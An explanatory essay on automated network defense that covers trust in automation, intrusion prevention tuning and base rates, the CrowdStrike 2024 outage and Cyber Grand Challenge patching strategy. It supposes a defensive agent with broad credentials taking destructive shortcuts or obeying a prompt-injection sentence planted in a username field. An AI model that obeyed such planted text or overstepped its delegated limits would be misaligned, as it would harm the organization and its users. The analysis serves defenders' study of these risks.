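# From narrow cyber reasoning systems to general-purpose AI agents in network defense

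## What does it mean to trust a machine to defend a network?

Automated network defense is the use of software that detects attacks on computer networks and acts against them without waiting for a person. Such software has been on sale since the 1990s. Most of it consists of narrow tools, such as traffic filters and automatic patchers, which have a fixed task and a fixed list of actions. More recently, organizations have begun to give the same work to general-purpose agents, which are language models that plan their own steps and use broad tools, such as a command line, to reach a goal stated in words. The main difference is the action space, the set of actions a system can take. An engineer can write out a traffic filter's action space on a page, but an agent with a command line has too many possible actions for anyone to list.

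### Alerts, containment and availability

Network defense starts with detection. Scarfone and Mell's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), written for NIST, the US standards agency, defines an alert as the notice that a detection program sends to administrators about an important event. An alert usually carries only basic information, so somebody has to look further. The guide is old, but its basic terms have held up, and NIST retired a 2012 draft revision without finishing it.

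Detection programs make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is harmless activity that the program flags as an attack, and a false negative is an attack that it misses. Scarfone and Mell say that no product can eliminate both, and that reducing one usually increases the other. Many organizations accept more false positives in order to miss fewer attacks. That is tolerable when an alarm only sends an email, but once software acts on the alarm, a false positive takes something away from a legitimate user.

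A containment action is a step that limits an intrusion, such as isolating a computer or disabling an account. It nearly always reduces availability, the degree to which a service keeps working for its legitimate users. (NIST's glossary gives the statutory definition of *availability*, "timely and reliable access to and use of information".) For example, cutting off all access to a mail server protects it from intruders but also prevents its users from getting their mail. Much of the argument about autonomous defense is over who may make that trade-off and how quickly.

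### One suspicious connection, five systems

Suppose a company runs its own mail server. At three in the morning, when nobody is awake to investigate, a computer at an unfamiliar address connects to the server and sends 1,000 characters in a field meant for a username of at most 20. This may be an old kind of attack that tries to take over a program by overrunning the memory set aside for the username, or it may be a broken script at one of the company's suppliers.

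An intrusion prevention system is a device or program that inspects traffic and blocks what it classifies as an attack. It can catch this connection by comparing the traffic with signatures, which are patterns taken from known attacks, or with a statistical profile of what is normal on this network. It can also check the traffic against the rules of the mail protocol, and an overlong username is one of Scarfone and Mell's examples of what such a check can find. The system can then drop the connection, block the address it came from, change a firewall's settings, or remove the harmful part of the traffic and let the rest through. Some products can even cause a patch to be applied. The system can also block all access to the mail server, which would stop the attack but also the company's mail. Administrators can see that this damaging option exists, and according to NIST's *Intrusion Detection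 and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin summarizing the guide, they can usually set for each type of alert whether the product may act and how.

A response playbook is a predefined sequence of steps that security software runs when a given alert appears. For the mail server, it might look up the address in a list of known attackers, search the logs for other visits from it, cut the server off from the internal network if the search finds any, and page the engineer on call. The steps can branch, but a person wrote every branch. The standards body OASIS maintains a common format for playbooks. *CACAO Security Playbooks Version 2.0* (2023), its specification, warns that most shared playbooks need some modification before they will run in another organization. This is inconvenient, but it means someone at the receiving organization has to read the playbook before using it.

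A cyber reasoning system is a program that finds software flaws, proves that they exist and repairs them without human help. It works on the mail server's code and does nothing about the connection. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) lists the main techniques of the early systems: fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed inputs until one breaks it; symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for the values that lead to a given point in the code; and binary patching, which edits the compiled program directly. For the mail server, the repair might be a few instructions that refuse the twenty-first character of a username. If the repair is right, the next overlong name does no harm. If it is wrong, the server may start turning away real users, and the cause will be hard to spot.

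A learned defender is a program that engineers train by trial and error to defend a simulated network. The training rewards it when the network survives an attack with little damage. At each step, it receives a fixed-size description of the network and picks one action from a fixed list, such as isolating the mail server or changing a firewall rule. Its list can be as short as the filter's, but nobody wrote the rule it uses to choose. Dotterrer and colleagues explain that this rule is encoded in the weights of a neural network, which people find hard to interpret, and that giving the defender a new action means changing its architecture.

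The company gives the general-purpose agent a command line on the mail server, an administrator's credentials (the passwords and keys that authorize its actions) and the instruction to keep the server secure. The agent might read the logs, find out who owns the address, recognize the supplier's broken script and write to the supplier. This is the best outcome, and no other system in the example could have produced it. But the agent can do whatever its credentials permit. It could also add a firewall rule, isolate the server or patch it. Or it could reset every employee's password, restore last week's backup and lose a week of mail, or switch the server off.

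No one can list everything the agent could type. A keyboard produces 95 printable characters, so there are 95^100, or close to 10^198, different lines of 100 characters. Nearly all are gibberish, but the rest are still too many to review, and the effect of a valid command depends on the commands before it. Credentials do set a real limit, since an agent with a read-only account cannot delete a mailbox through that account. But companies mostly set those limits for human administrators, relying on them to judge which permitted actions were reasonable responses to a strange login.

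The attacker also wrote some of what the agent reads. Those 1,000 characters could be an English sentence saying that the address belongs to the company's auditors and that the firewall should always admit it. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material an agent reads, and the agent treats it as an instruction. A filter that checks username length will flag the sentence just as it would flag 1,000 random letters.

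### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on a machine, and trustworthiness is whether that reliance is warranted. Either can exist without the other, and *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on machines, opens with cases of both kinds. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty kept trusting a navigation system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Lee and See call trust that exceeds what the machine can do "overtrust", trust that falls short of it "distrust", and trust that matches it "calibrated".

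Lee and See also separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behavior. An engineer with forty alerts waiting may rely on an agent without trusting it much, because there is no time to check it. A company's decision to deploy an agent is therefore weak evidence that its staff trust the agent, and weaker evidence that the agent deserves their trust.

Calibration can fail in subtler ways than overtrust. In Lee and See's terms, trust has low "resolution" when large differences in a machine's ability produce only small differences in how far people trust it. It has low "specificity" when people judge a whole system rather than its separate functions. Both failures look likely with general-purpose agents. An agent may be excellent at reading logs but poor at judging whether a server can safely go offline, and a user who sees only a fluent written report has little basis for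 telling which task it does well.

The experimental work goes back to Bonnie Muir's doctoral research at Toronto in the 1980s. In *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), Muir and Moray had people supervise a simulated industrial plant and rate their trust in its automatic controls. The ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. The study also tested whether distrust spreads. According to Eurocontrol's *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (2003), a literature review for air traffic control, distrust spread between two functions of a single component. A faulty display on a pump lowered trust in that pump's controls, even though the controls worked properly. Distrust did not spread between similar but independent systems. A company that runs a filter, a set of playbooks and a patching system has several separate things to trust. If one language model does all three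 jobs, those jobs are probably more like the functions of a single pump, though no one in the 1990s was testing anything like such a model.

People also trust machines they know to be flawed, so perceived competence does not fully explain trust. The Eurocontrol review describes an alarm that warns controllers of aircraft on conflicting paths. Controllers came to rely on it despite its known reliability problems. According to the review, this was because they understood its limits and could see its benefits. Traffic filters fit this description well, because administrators know that filters raise false alarms and know roughly what the consequences will be.

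Lee and See argue that trust matters less in stable settings that run on written procedures than in situations where a machine is too complex to understand fully and no procedure can specify the behavior needed, because people then have to rely on expectations about goals instead of fixed rules. An organization makes this change when it replaces a playbook with an agent. It also delegates, giving the system authority to act within stated limits while a person or organization stays answerable. A playbook already contains those limits, but someone has to define an agent's limits separately.

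### Four grounds for trusting narrow tools

Lee and See sort the information that supports trust in automation into three kinds: performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Narrow tools in network defense offered evidence of all three kinds, plus a fourth reason to trust them.

A known list of actions is evidence about how the filter works. An administrator can consider the worst result of each action and switch off any that could do more harm than the company could bear. This limits the harm from the filter's mistakes before anyone has seen the attack, although it doesn't make the filter right more often.

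Narrow tools also have a measurable objective, which an instruction such as "keep the server secure" lacks. Testers can count the attacks a filter stops and the legitimate connections it drops, and they can check whether a patched program still crashes on the input that used to crash it. Any such count is a proxy objective, a measurable target used in place of what the owner wants, which is for the mail to arrive and for intruders to stay out. A filter that dropped every connection would score perfectly on missed attacks, but it would also block the mail. That would be a destructive shortcut, an action that meets the stated objective by damaging something the owner wanted kept. Narrow tools can do this in principle, but their short list of actions leaves few shortcuts to find, and an engineer who also counts dropped legitimate connections will soon notice the obvious one.

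Repeatable tests provide evidence about performance. Signature matching does little more than compare strings of characters, so the same traffic always gets the same verdict, and a laboratory result should hold in the server room. Such results are also needed for certification, a formal finding, based on tests and documents, that a product meets stated requirements. However, Scarfone and Mell wrote that thorough hands-on testing of intrusion detection products was often infeasible in practice, because it took considerable resources and the field had no standard test method or test suites. Filters that continually update their profile of normal traffic are even less repeatable, since a patient attacker can increase malicious activity so slowly that the filter absorbs it into the profile.

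The remaining ground for trust is that errors can be undone. In its specification, OASIS distinguishes mitigation, such as temporarily quarantining an affected device, from remediation, which fixes the underlying problem, and expects mitigation steps to be reversed once the fix is in. An administrator who finds in the morning that the filter blocked a supplier can unblock it. Reversibility is not among Lee and See's three kinds of information because it doesn't show whether the machine will act well. It only makes it less harmful to find out by letting the machine act. Reversibility also has limits, even for narrow tools. OASIS cautions that the need to undo earlier steps depends on how people built and ran the playbook, and unblocking the supplier does not recover an order that the supplier gave up trying to send overnight.

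The grounds for trust also support one another. When a system's actions are on a list, someone can check whether each one can be undone, and a tester can try them all. Without the list, reversibility is harder to establish and tests are less informative, even if nothing else about the system has changed. Lee and See report that trust with several bases tends to be stable, while trust with a single basis is fragile. Trust in an agent based only on its good track record would therefore be fragile.

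The systems arrived within about a decade. In 2016 the US defense research agency DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas, where cyber reasoning systems competed without human help. Research on learned defenders centered on simulators such as CybORG, which appeared in 2021, and OASIS issued versions of its playbook format in 2021 and 2023. In 2024 Fang and colleagues reported that agents built on the language model GPT-4 could exploit 87% of a set of already disclosed flaws when given the public descriptions. In 2025 OpenAI introduced Aardvark, an agent that reads source code, confirms flaws in an isolated environment and writes patches. In September of that year the AI company Anthropic detected attackers using its model Claude to break into several networks with little human direction. Dotterrer and colleagues, at the US Army Cyber Institute, count this as the first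 documented autonomous cyber attack. By 2026 the leading models could attack networks of many computers without the specialized supporting software that earlier agents had needed, and defenders were automating their own work in response.

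## Why are intrusion prevention tools and response playbooks allowed to act alone?

Administrators gave these tools authority gradually. They began with software that only raised alerts, then let it block the few kinds of traffic it was almost never wrong about. Later they added playbooks that collect evidence, playbooks that ask permission, and software that isolates some computers without supervision. Before each extension, someone could estimate how often the tool would be wrong and how much harm a wrong action would do.

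### Authority in stages

The usual vocabulary for such arrangements comes from research on people who supervise machines, such as pilots and air traffic controllers. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four functions that can each be automated to a different degree: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The paper also uses a ten-level scale for how much the computer decides. At level 1 the computer offers no help, and at level 4 it suggests one action. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then reports to the person, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

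Because detection and blocking are separate functions, a company can automate the first almost completely and still leave every decision about the second to its staff. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* recommends starting a new filter with only a few sensors running and their blocking features off, because an untuned filter raises many false alarms. Some products also have a simulation mode, which records what the filter would have blocked without blocking it. If the company with the mail server ran its filter in this mode for a month, the engineer would probably find the supplier's broken script in the log, and no mail would have gone missing.

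Laboratory tests can't replace this trial. *NIP Attacks in the Bud*, a review of two early intrusion prevention devices in the trade magazine Network Computing, reported no false positives on a test bed where the testers had generated all the traffic. On the magazine's live network, the same devices raised many false alarms, some of them about an ordinary instant-messaging program. Tuning reduced the number considerably, but the testers still had to choose carefully which alerts could trigger a block.

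The next stage is to turn on blocking for those alerts only. Network Computing advised administrators to test each candidate signature on their own traffic and to disregard a vendor's assurance that it rarely misfires. It also advised blocking addresses only briefly, because internet providers reassign them and the next user may be a customer. Signatures are good candidates for early blocking because an analyst can often read the pattern and see why it matched. Statistical profiles are harder to trust for blocking. Scarfone and Mell note that analysts often struggle to work out why a profile raised an alert, and that a large monthly file transfer may look like an attack because it didn't occur while the profile was being built.

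Playbooks that only gather facts were easier to automate, since looking up an address or searching a log changes nothing on the network. In the OASIS playbook format, an author can give a playbook an impact score from 1 to 100, which measures how much the playbook itself affects the organization, regardless of the attack's severity. A purely investigative playbook would score 1, and one that adds firewall rules would score higher. The format is machine-readable, and authors can sign playbooks digitally so that recipients can check who wrote them and whether anyone has altered them since.

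A playbook at level 5 collects the evidence, prepares the containment action and waits for an engineer to approve it. This keeps a person in charge, but Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. An engineer who used to investigate the strange login now reviews a finished case, and on a busy night may approve it without reading it. Someone also has to decide in advance what the playbook does if the engineer does not respond.

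Automatic containment is at level 7 because the software isolates an employee's laptop and then tells the staff. Administrators usually pair it with a list of machines that it may never isolate, such as the mail server or the server that checks everyone's passwords. The list protects machines that the company can't risk losing by mistake, even though an intruder may well be on them, so it differs from a filter's whitelist, which names sources that an administrator believes to be harmless. Some practitioners exempt whole networks. O'Reilly's *Why not intrusion prevention?*, an extract from a book on industrial security, recommends keeping automatic blocking entirely out of the zone that runs industrial equipment, because of what a false positive could do there.

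### A million sessions a day

Administrators were so selective because, when attacks are rare, even an accurate rule can block more legitimate sessions than malicious ones. Suppose a network carries a million sessions a day, of which 100 are malicious, and a detection rule catches 99% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the legitimate ones. If the rule is allowed to block sessions, it will stop 99 malicious ones a day, but it will also stop about 1,000 legitimate ones (0.1% of 999,900), so only 9% of its blocks will be correct.

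The cause is the base rate, the share of all sessions that are malicious, which here is 1 in 10,000. Write p for the base rate, d for the share of attacks that the rule detects and f for the share of legitimate sessions that it wrongly flags. The share of blocks that are right is then

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

When p is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny too. Improving detection barely helps. The table compares the original rule with some alternatives on the same traffic.

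| Rule | Attacks blocked per day | Legitimate sessions blocked per day | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: detects 99%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Perfect detection, wrongly flags 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Detects 99%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Narrow signature: detects 50%, wrongly flags one in a million | 50 | 1 | 98% |
| Original rule plus a second check | 79 | 10 | 89% |

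The narrow signature misses half the attacks and is a much worse detector than the original rule. But an administrator can safely let it block traffic. The original rule should only raise alerts or start a playbook.

The last row of the table shows the effect of adding a fact-gathering playbook. It assumes that the playbook checks each flagged session against other evidence, and that 80% of the real attacks but only 1% of the false alarms stay flagged. That leaves 79 of the 99 attacks and 10 of the 1,000 false alarms. This only works if the second check is reasonably independent of the first. If the supplier's address is on a list of suspicious addresses because its broken script set off alarms at other companies, checking the list will repeat the original mistake.

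Human approval can't make the original rule workable, because the rule produces about 1,100 alarms a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 92 hours, or the full shifts of eleven or twelve people. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that the most common size for a fully staffed security operations center, the team that watches an organization's networks, is between two and ten people, and they also have other work to do.

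The harm done by a wrong block matters as well. The original rule makes about ten wrong blocks for every right one, so blocking is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than ten times as much harm as a wrong block. Dropping one connection may pass this test, because a legitimate sender can often try again, but isolating the mail server probably won't. Open Exam Prep's *IPS, Prevention, and Blocking Decisions*, a study guide for a security exam, gives the example of a hospital where a rule against an old attack also blocks medical images, because the imaging software uses its protocol in an unusual way. The same rule might be fine in an office. An exemption list lets defenders make this judgment separately for each machine.

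In real traffic, wrong blocks tend to cluster. If the supplier's script accounts for 900 of the 1,000, a single exception for that script removes most of the problem, and much of tuning consists of adding such exceptions. Nobody knows the true number of attacks, so d and p are partly guesswork. But almost all traffic is legitimate, so an administrator can get a good estimate of f by running a rule in simulation mode and examining what it flags. Trust in a well-tuned filter is reasonable in large part because f, the number that matters most for permission to block, is also the easiest to measure.

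### Failing open and failing closed

A filter can also do harm when it breaks. Inline sensors sit in the path of the traffic, so somebody has to choose whether a broken sensor fails open, which lets all traffic through uninspected, or fails closed, which blocks all of it.

In the example network, an hour contains about 42,000 sessions, of which about four are malicious. If the filter fails open for an hour, those four attacks go uninspected. If it fails closed, nearly 42,000 legitimate sessions fail. On these numbers, failing closed makes sense only where one successful attack would do more harm than about 10,000 lost sessions. That may be true of a network segment that holds state secrets but is unlikely for a mail server. Open Exam Prep gives the conventional advice to fail open on paths where availability is critical and closed in high-security segments. However, the calculation assumes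 that attacks arrive at their usual rate, and an attacker who knows how to crash the filter can time attacks for when it is down.

Overload raises a milder form of the same choice. Scarfone and Mell recommend inline sensors that recognize when they are falling behind and then either pass some kinds of traffic with little or no analysis or drop low-priority traffic. Passive sensors avoid the problem because they watch a copy of the traffic, so the original keeps flowing if they break. But they are poor at stopping attacks, because the messages they send to make both sides close a connection often arrive after the attack has finished.

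A playbook can also fail open or closed when nobody answers a request for approval at three in the morning. It fails open if it drops the request and closed if it isolates the machine anyway. Failing closed moves the playbook from level 5 to level 6, because it now acts unless the engineer objects. A company could reasonably choose to fail open for its mail server and closed for a laptop that nobody is using.

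### What security teams let run unattended

Most security teams have automated part of their response and kept people involved in the rest. The best recent evidence is the *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025), from the SANS Institute, a training organization that regularly surveys security staff. Vendors sponsor these surveys, but SANS instructors write them up and report the breakdown of answers. In the 2025 survey, 66% of organizations had partly automated their response to threats, 13% had fully automated it and 15% had not automated it at all. Partial automation can range from looking up an address to isolating a server.

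The fully automated share was 16% a year earlier. Lemon suggests that the drop reflects caution about false positives and business disruption, but with about 300 respondents, a three-point drop could easily be chance. The evidence that false positives are a growing burden is stronger. The share of respondents who named them as a challenge rose from 64% to 73%, and the share who encounter them very frequently rose from 13% to 20%.

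Predefined playbooks remain the main way to connect detection to response. Lemon found that 76% of organizations use them for this, compared with 36% that use machine learning. Response times also suggest that people are still involved, because software that isolates computers by itself wouldn't normally need hours. Only 3% of respondents said their organization typically takes seconds to go from detecting a confirmed threat to assessing or containing it, while 40% said minutes and 38% said hours.

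An older SANS survey, from 2024, is more informative about which kinds of work teams automate. Teams had most often automated their response to phishing emails (52%), followed by managing known software flaws (43%) and adding background information to alerts (42%). Adding information carries almost no risk, and a wrongly quarantined email is usually easy to restore. This pattern fits the arithmetic, although the survey didn't ask teams for their reasons.

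Many security teams use AI, but few have delegated much to it. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that 79% of respondents use AI or machine-learning tools, while only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. An analyst who pastes an alert into a chatbot counts as using AI but hasn't given it authority to act. The survey's method is clearer than most, as SANS (2026) reports 444 qualified responses from practitioners and a separate survey of 69 senior executives.

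Bromiley (2026), in *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*, asked more directly about authority. Automated incident response was among the most common uses of AI, at 39%, but only 7% of those using AI in security said that it ran with very little oversight. Asked which decisions they would trust AI to make without human involvement, 49% of practitioners chose classifying threats, 37% chose incident response and 30% chose confirming that a threat is real. It is strange that more people would trust AI to respond to a threat than to confirm it, since a response is only as good as the confirmation before it. Only 17% formally track the false-positive rate of their AI tools. Teams that don't track it lack the measurement that was used to decide which traffic filters could block.

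A survey by Darktrace, which sells software that responds to attacks autonomously, found that 14% of security professionals let AI take some remediation actions independently, 70% require human approval and 13% allow only recommendations. Among executives, 18% believed their AI had this independence, so some of them may not know how their own organizations work. Darktrace's figures deserve less weight because it has a commercial interest in the subject. Still, its 14% is close to the SANS figure of 13% for fully automated response, although the two surveys asked different questions.

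### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

A security tool can harm its owner even when its actions against intruders are carefully limited. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a routine update to Falcon, a program that runs on customers' computers to detect and block attacks. Windows computers that received the update crashed, then crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers were affected. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but the crashes caused major disruption at hospitals and airlines, according to TechTarget's news report *CrowdStrike*.

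The update contained patterns for the program to match, but no new program code. CrowdStrike sends customers such patterns in content files between new versions of the program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes this content as "configuration data" and traces the crash to a miscount in a type of pattern the company added in February 2024, for attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition of this type listed 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20.

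This did no harm for five months. Every pattern of the new type had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matched any value, so the program never tried to read the 21st value. On July 19 the company released a pattern that required a specific value in that field. When the program tried to read the 21st value, it went past the end of its list and crashed.

Several checks could have caught the mistake. The company had run automated tests on the new type, but all 12 test cases used a wildcard in the 21st field. A separate program validated each new pattern against the definition, and since the definition specified 21 inputs, the pattern passed. The part of Falcon that read the values didn't check whether it had reached the end of the list. Microsoft's certification tests covered each new version of the program, but only with the content files that existed at the time. A staged rollout would have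 exposed the fault on a small number of machines first, but CrowdStrike released the new patterns without one.

Falcon crashed the computer it was protecting because part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an invalid memory read can halt the whole machine. Crashing the computer was not on any list of actions Falcon was supposed to take, but a program's privileges determine how much damage it can do when it fails. Falcon had a narrow function and very broad privileges, and it failed closed in a way that no customer had chosen.

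Repeatability, normally a reason to trust narrow tools, made the damage worse. The same file caused the same crash on millions of machines almost at once. Recovery was slow because a computer that keeps crashing can't reliably download a corrected file. Many customers recovered within hours, but it took until July 29 for about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon to be back online.

The tool's narrowness helped with the repair. CrowdStrike could identify the exact field, the missing check and the inadequate tests, and within days it added a check that stops the program from reading past the end of the list. The company could also test every field of every pattern type with something other than a wildcard, because their number was finite. Few failures of a general-purpose agent are likely to be explained this precisely.

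The larger fix was to release updates in stages as well. Customers could already decide what Falcon was allowed to do on their computers, but a new content file could reach all of them at once. CrowdStrike now sends new patterns to a small test group and then to successively larger groups, pausing at each step to check for crashes or a surge of false alarms. Customers can also choose when and where to install the files. Scarfone and Mell had similarly advised organizations in 2007 to test signature updates on a spare sensor before applying them, except in emergencies, when a new attack is already doing damage and nothing else will stop it. That exception is hard to avoid because CrowdStrike created these content files to respond quickly to new attacks, and every stage of testing leaves some customers unprotected for longer.

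## What did the Cyber Grand Challenge show about automatic patching?

Unlike filters and playbooks, cyber reasoning systems rewrite the program they are protecting. A mistake in a repair is therefore harder to notice than a wrongly blocked address. DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge was the first tournament in which machines made such repairs with no human help. The organizers measured how well the repairs stopped attacks and how much they damaged the programs, so the contest is unusually good evidence on how far to trust automatic patching.

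### From 131 programs to seven finalists

More than 100 teams signed up for the Cyber Grand Challenge. Twenty-eight took part in the qualifier on June 3, 2015, according to LegitBS's *What is Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), a preview by the organizers of a related hacking contest. Each team's system received 131 compiled programs, without source code, and had 24 hours to find the flaws and submit repaired versions. Every program contained at least one deliberate flaw, so the systems never had to determine whether a program needed repair.

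The top seven systems competed in the final in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. It ran for 96 rounds of at least five minutes each and used 82 services (programs that answer requests over a network), usually 15 at a time. Each system defended its own copies of the services and attacked its rivals' copies, and the teams could not intervene. DARPA (2016) awarded $2 million to Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, $1 million to Xandra, from the team TECHx, and $750,000 to Mechanical Phish, from researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

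The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA built for the contest. DECREE has only seven system calls, the requests a program can make of its operating system, while Linux has more than 300. Programs can use them to send and receive data, wait, reserve and release memory, get random numbers and stop, but not to store files. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) reports that several members of the Santa Barbara group thought this simplification did more than anything else to make the contest possible. The main analysis methods need a hand-built model of every system call, and seven are far easier to model than 300.

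### Finding, proving and repairing a flaw

The systems began by fuzzing, or trying malformed inputs until one broke the program. Their fuzzers kept any input that reached new parts of the code and altered it further. Fuzzing is fast. The security company Trail of Bits reports in *The Past, Present, and Future of Cyberdyne* (Goodman and Dinaburg, 2018) that one copy of its fuzzer typically made a million runs an hour. But a fuzzer can get stuck at a password check, because random changes almost never produce the right password.

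Symbolic execution can get past such a check by solving for an input that passes it. This is slow, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of branches in the code. Mechanical Phish therefore let a fuzzer explore the program and used symbolic execution only when the fuzzer got stuck.

*Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the next steps with a function much like the mail server's username field. The function sets aside 20 bytes for a name without checking its length. The next four bytes in memory hold the return address, which determines where the program continues when the function ends. The fuzzer soon tries a longer name, which overwrites the return address and crashes the program. Symbolic execution of the same input then shows that bytes 21 to 24 of the name control where the program goes next. The system uses an equation solver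 to produce a working attack, a name whose first 20 bytes are attack code and whose next four are the address of that code.

In the qualifier, a crash was enough to prove a flaw. In the final, a system had to either crash the rival's program with particular values it had agreed with the organizers beforehand, which showed that it controlled the program, or read four bytes from a secret area of memory.

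The systems repaired programs without their source code by rewriting the compiled program in one of two ways. One method replaces an instruction with a jump to added code, which then jumps back. The other converts the whole program into a more readable form, inserts the new code and rebuilds the program. Rebuilding produces a faster program but is more likely to break it, because an ordinary number in compiled code can look like a memory address. If the rewriter mistakes a number for an address, it may change a value the program needs.

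Most of Mechanical Phish's repairs were generic. One scrambled every return address with a random number at the start of a function and unscrambled it at the end. An attacker who used an overlong name to overwrite the address could no longer choose where the program went, but the program would probably still crash. A real mail server with this patch would therefore be safe from takeover but still easy to crash. The team also planned targeted repairs, which correct the particular flaw, but never finished them.

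### Availability times security times evaluation

A service's score for each round was the product of three numbers:

score = availability × security × evaluation.

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1. Each service's author supplied a generator for thousands of test requests, along with rules for recognizing a correct answer. The organizers ran these tests on the patched program and compared its speed, memory use and file size with the original's. The availability score was the lower of the results for function and performance. The security score was 2 if no rival had proved a flaw in the service that round, and 1 if any had. The evaluation score, which rewarded attack, was 1 plus the share of the six rivals whose copies of the service the system had broken into.

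The scoring rule's designers included availability because a program that does nothing is perfectly secure. In *House Rules*, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018) explain that they multiplied the component scores so that no team could win by excelling at only one part of the job. A service with zero availability scored zero however secure it was, so teams gained nothing from the equivalent of a filter that drops every connection.

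The security score was a weaker measure. In the qualifier, a repair earned nothing unless it stopped at least one of the organizers' own attacks. The designers dropped those attacks from the final because they expected the programs to change too much for the attacks to keep working. A flawed service could therefore score 2 in every round as long as no rival exploited it, so the score was only a proxy for whether the flaw was gone.

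### When was a patch worth installing?

Replacing a program took it out of service for one round, during which it scored zero. Price and colleagues wanted this penalty to imitate real downtime, and it gave each system a reason not to patch.

Suppose a service is in play for ten rounds, patches work perfectly, and the system notices a successful attack at once. Leaving aside any points for attacking, the service scores 2 in a normal round, 1 in a round when a rival breaks in, and 0 in the round when it is being replaced.

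| Strategy | No attack succeeds | An attack works from round 4 on |
|---|---|---|
| Never patch | 20 | 13 |
| Patch before round 4 | 18 | 18 |
| Patch after the first successful attack | 20 | 17 |

Patching early loses two points whether or not an attack comes, and saves one point for every round in which an attack would have succeeded. It is worthwhile only if the system can expect to prevent successful attacks in more than two rounds. A patch that breaks the program is worse than no patch. If the system installs one in response to the attack in round 4 and leaves it in place, the service ends with 7 points instead of 13.

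In the final, rivals proved only 20 of the 82 services vulnerable. Mechanical Phish had patched nearly everything it could, because its builders, Team Shellphish, expected attacks on about 70%. The team calculates that it lost about 17,000 points to the resulting downtime and that never patching would have moved the system from third place to second. A machine that connected and then did nothing would have scored 255,678, slightly more than Mechanical Phish's 254,452. An independent count in *The Only Winning Move* (fuzyll, 2016) puts the do-nothing score at 258,500, which would also have been third. Both do-nothing scores assume that rivals used every attack that would have worked on an unpatched program. If some rivals held attacks back because everyone else had patched, doing nothing would have scored less.

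Problems with Mechanical Phish's patches hurt its score at least as much as its policy of patching everything. The totals that fuzyll published imply that attacks succeeded in 259 of 1,422 service-rounds (one service in play for one round). That is an average of 3.2 successful rounds per service, above the break-even point of two. On these figures, a system that patched all 82 services early and flawlessly would have scored about 268,000 without attacking anyone, almost 10,000 more than a system that did nothing. Mechanical Phish did worse because some of its patches broke services, some failed to stop attacks, and a timing bug made it submit different patches for the same service in different rounds.

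Flawless patching after the first successful attack would have scored even higher, at roughly 278,000 points, compared with Mayhem's winning score of 270,042. Price and colleagues recommend this strategy, but it depends on noticing the attack. Team Shellphish found this very difficult because a crash didn't necessarily mean that a rival had broken in, and replaying the recorded traffic was unreliable. In hindsight, the team's best substitute was to patch a service only after Mechanical Phish had developed its own attack on it, on the theory that rivals would soon find the same flaw. The team calculated that this strategy would have won the competition.

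Mayhem patched only ten programs. In *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy*, Brumley (2018), who runs the company that made Mayhem, says the builders had to automate, among other things, the decision not to install a harmful patch. Mayhem was also lucky that it already had a large lead when it failed partway through the final. It launched no successful attacks after round 49, and in fuzyll's round-by-round table, its score from round 71 to round 94 is exactly what a machine that did nothing would have earned.

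These results depend on how the designers scored the contest. They penalized a round of downtime twice as heavily as a round of being hacked, and an attacked service returned to full marks as soon as the attacks stopped. A company can't get its secrets back once an intruder has copied its mail, so it should usually be more willing to patch than the contest's winner was.

### Bad feedback, bad tests and back doors

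Price and colleagues describe several unnamed systems that handled their own patches badly. One sensibly waited for an attack before replacing a program, but never replaced it again, even when the organizers' feedback put the new program's availability at zero. At the last minute, its builders had removed the code that responded to poor availability. Attackers could only halve a service's score, so for those services the defense did more harm than the attacks.

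Another system replaced all but three of its services and restored the original program whenever it received feedback that availability was poor. However, the services shared one computer. When one used too much processing power, the others slowed down as well, and the system removed patches that had nothing wrong with them.

Mechanical Phish had a similar problem. After it patched a single service in round 39, the measured performance of all its other patched services fell sharply, and it withdrew every patch. Its score fell from 2,792 in that round to 1,048 in the next, when doing nothing would have earned 2,900. Team Shellphish treats this as a fault in the scoring. Price and colleagues report that at least two teams slowed their own services with flawed replacements, and that another team's attacks contained endless loops, apparently meant to slow its rivals. A system couldn't tell from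 the measurement alone which of these had happened, so a rule that always removes the patch is right in only some cases.

Earlier testing had also led the Mechanical Phish team to underestimate how often its patches would cause problems. On programs from the qualifier, fewer than 2% of the patches broke a program or slowed it too much, so the team dropped thorough testing during the final. The system only checked that a patched program didn't crash on a few simple inputs, such as the letter B or a blank line. It had to withdraw 17 of its 78 patches, or 22%, in the final.

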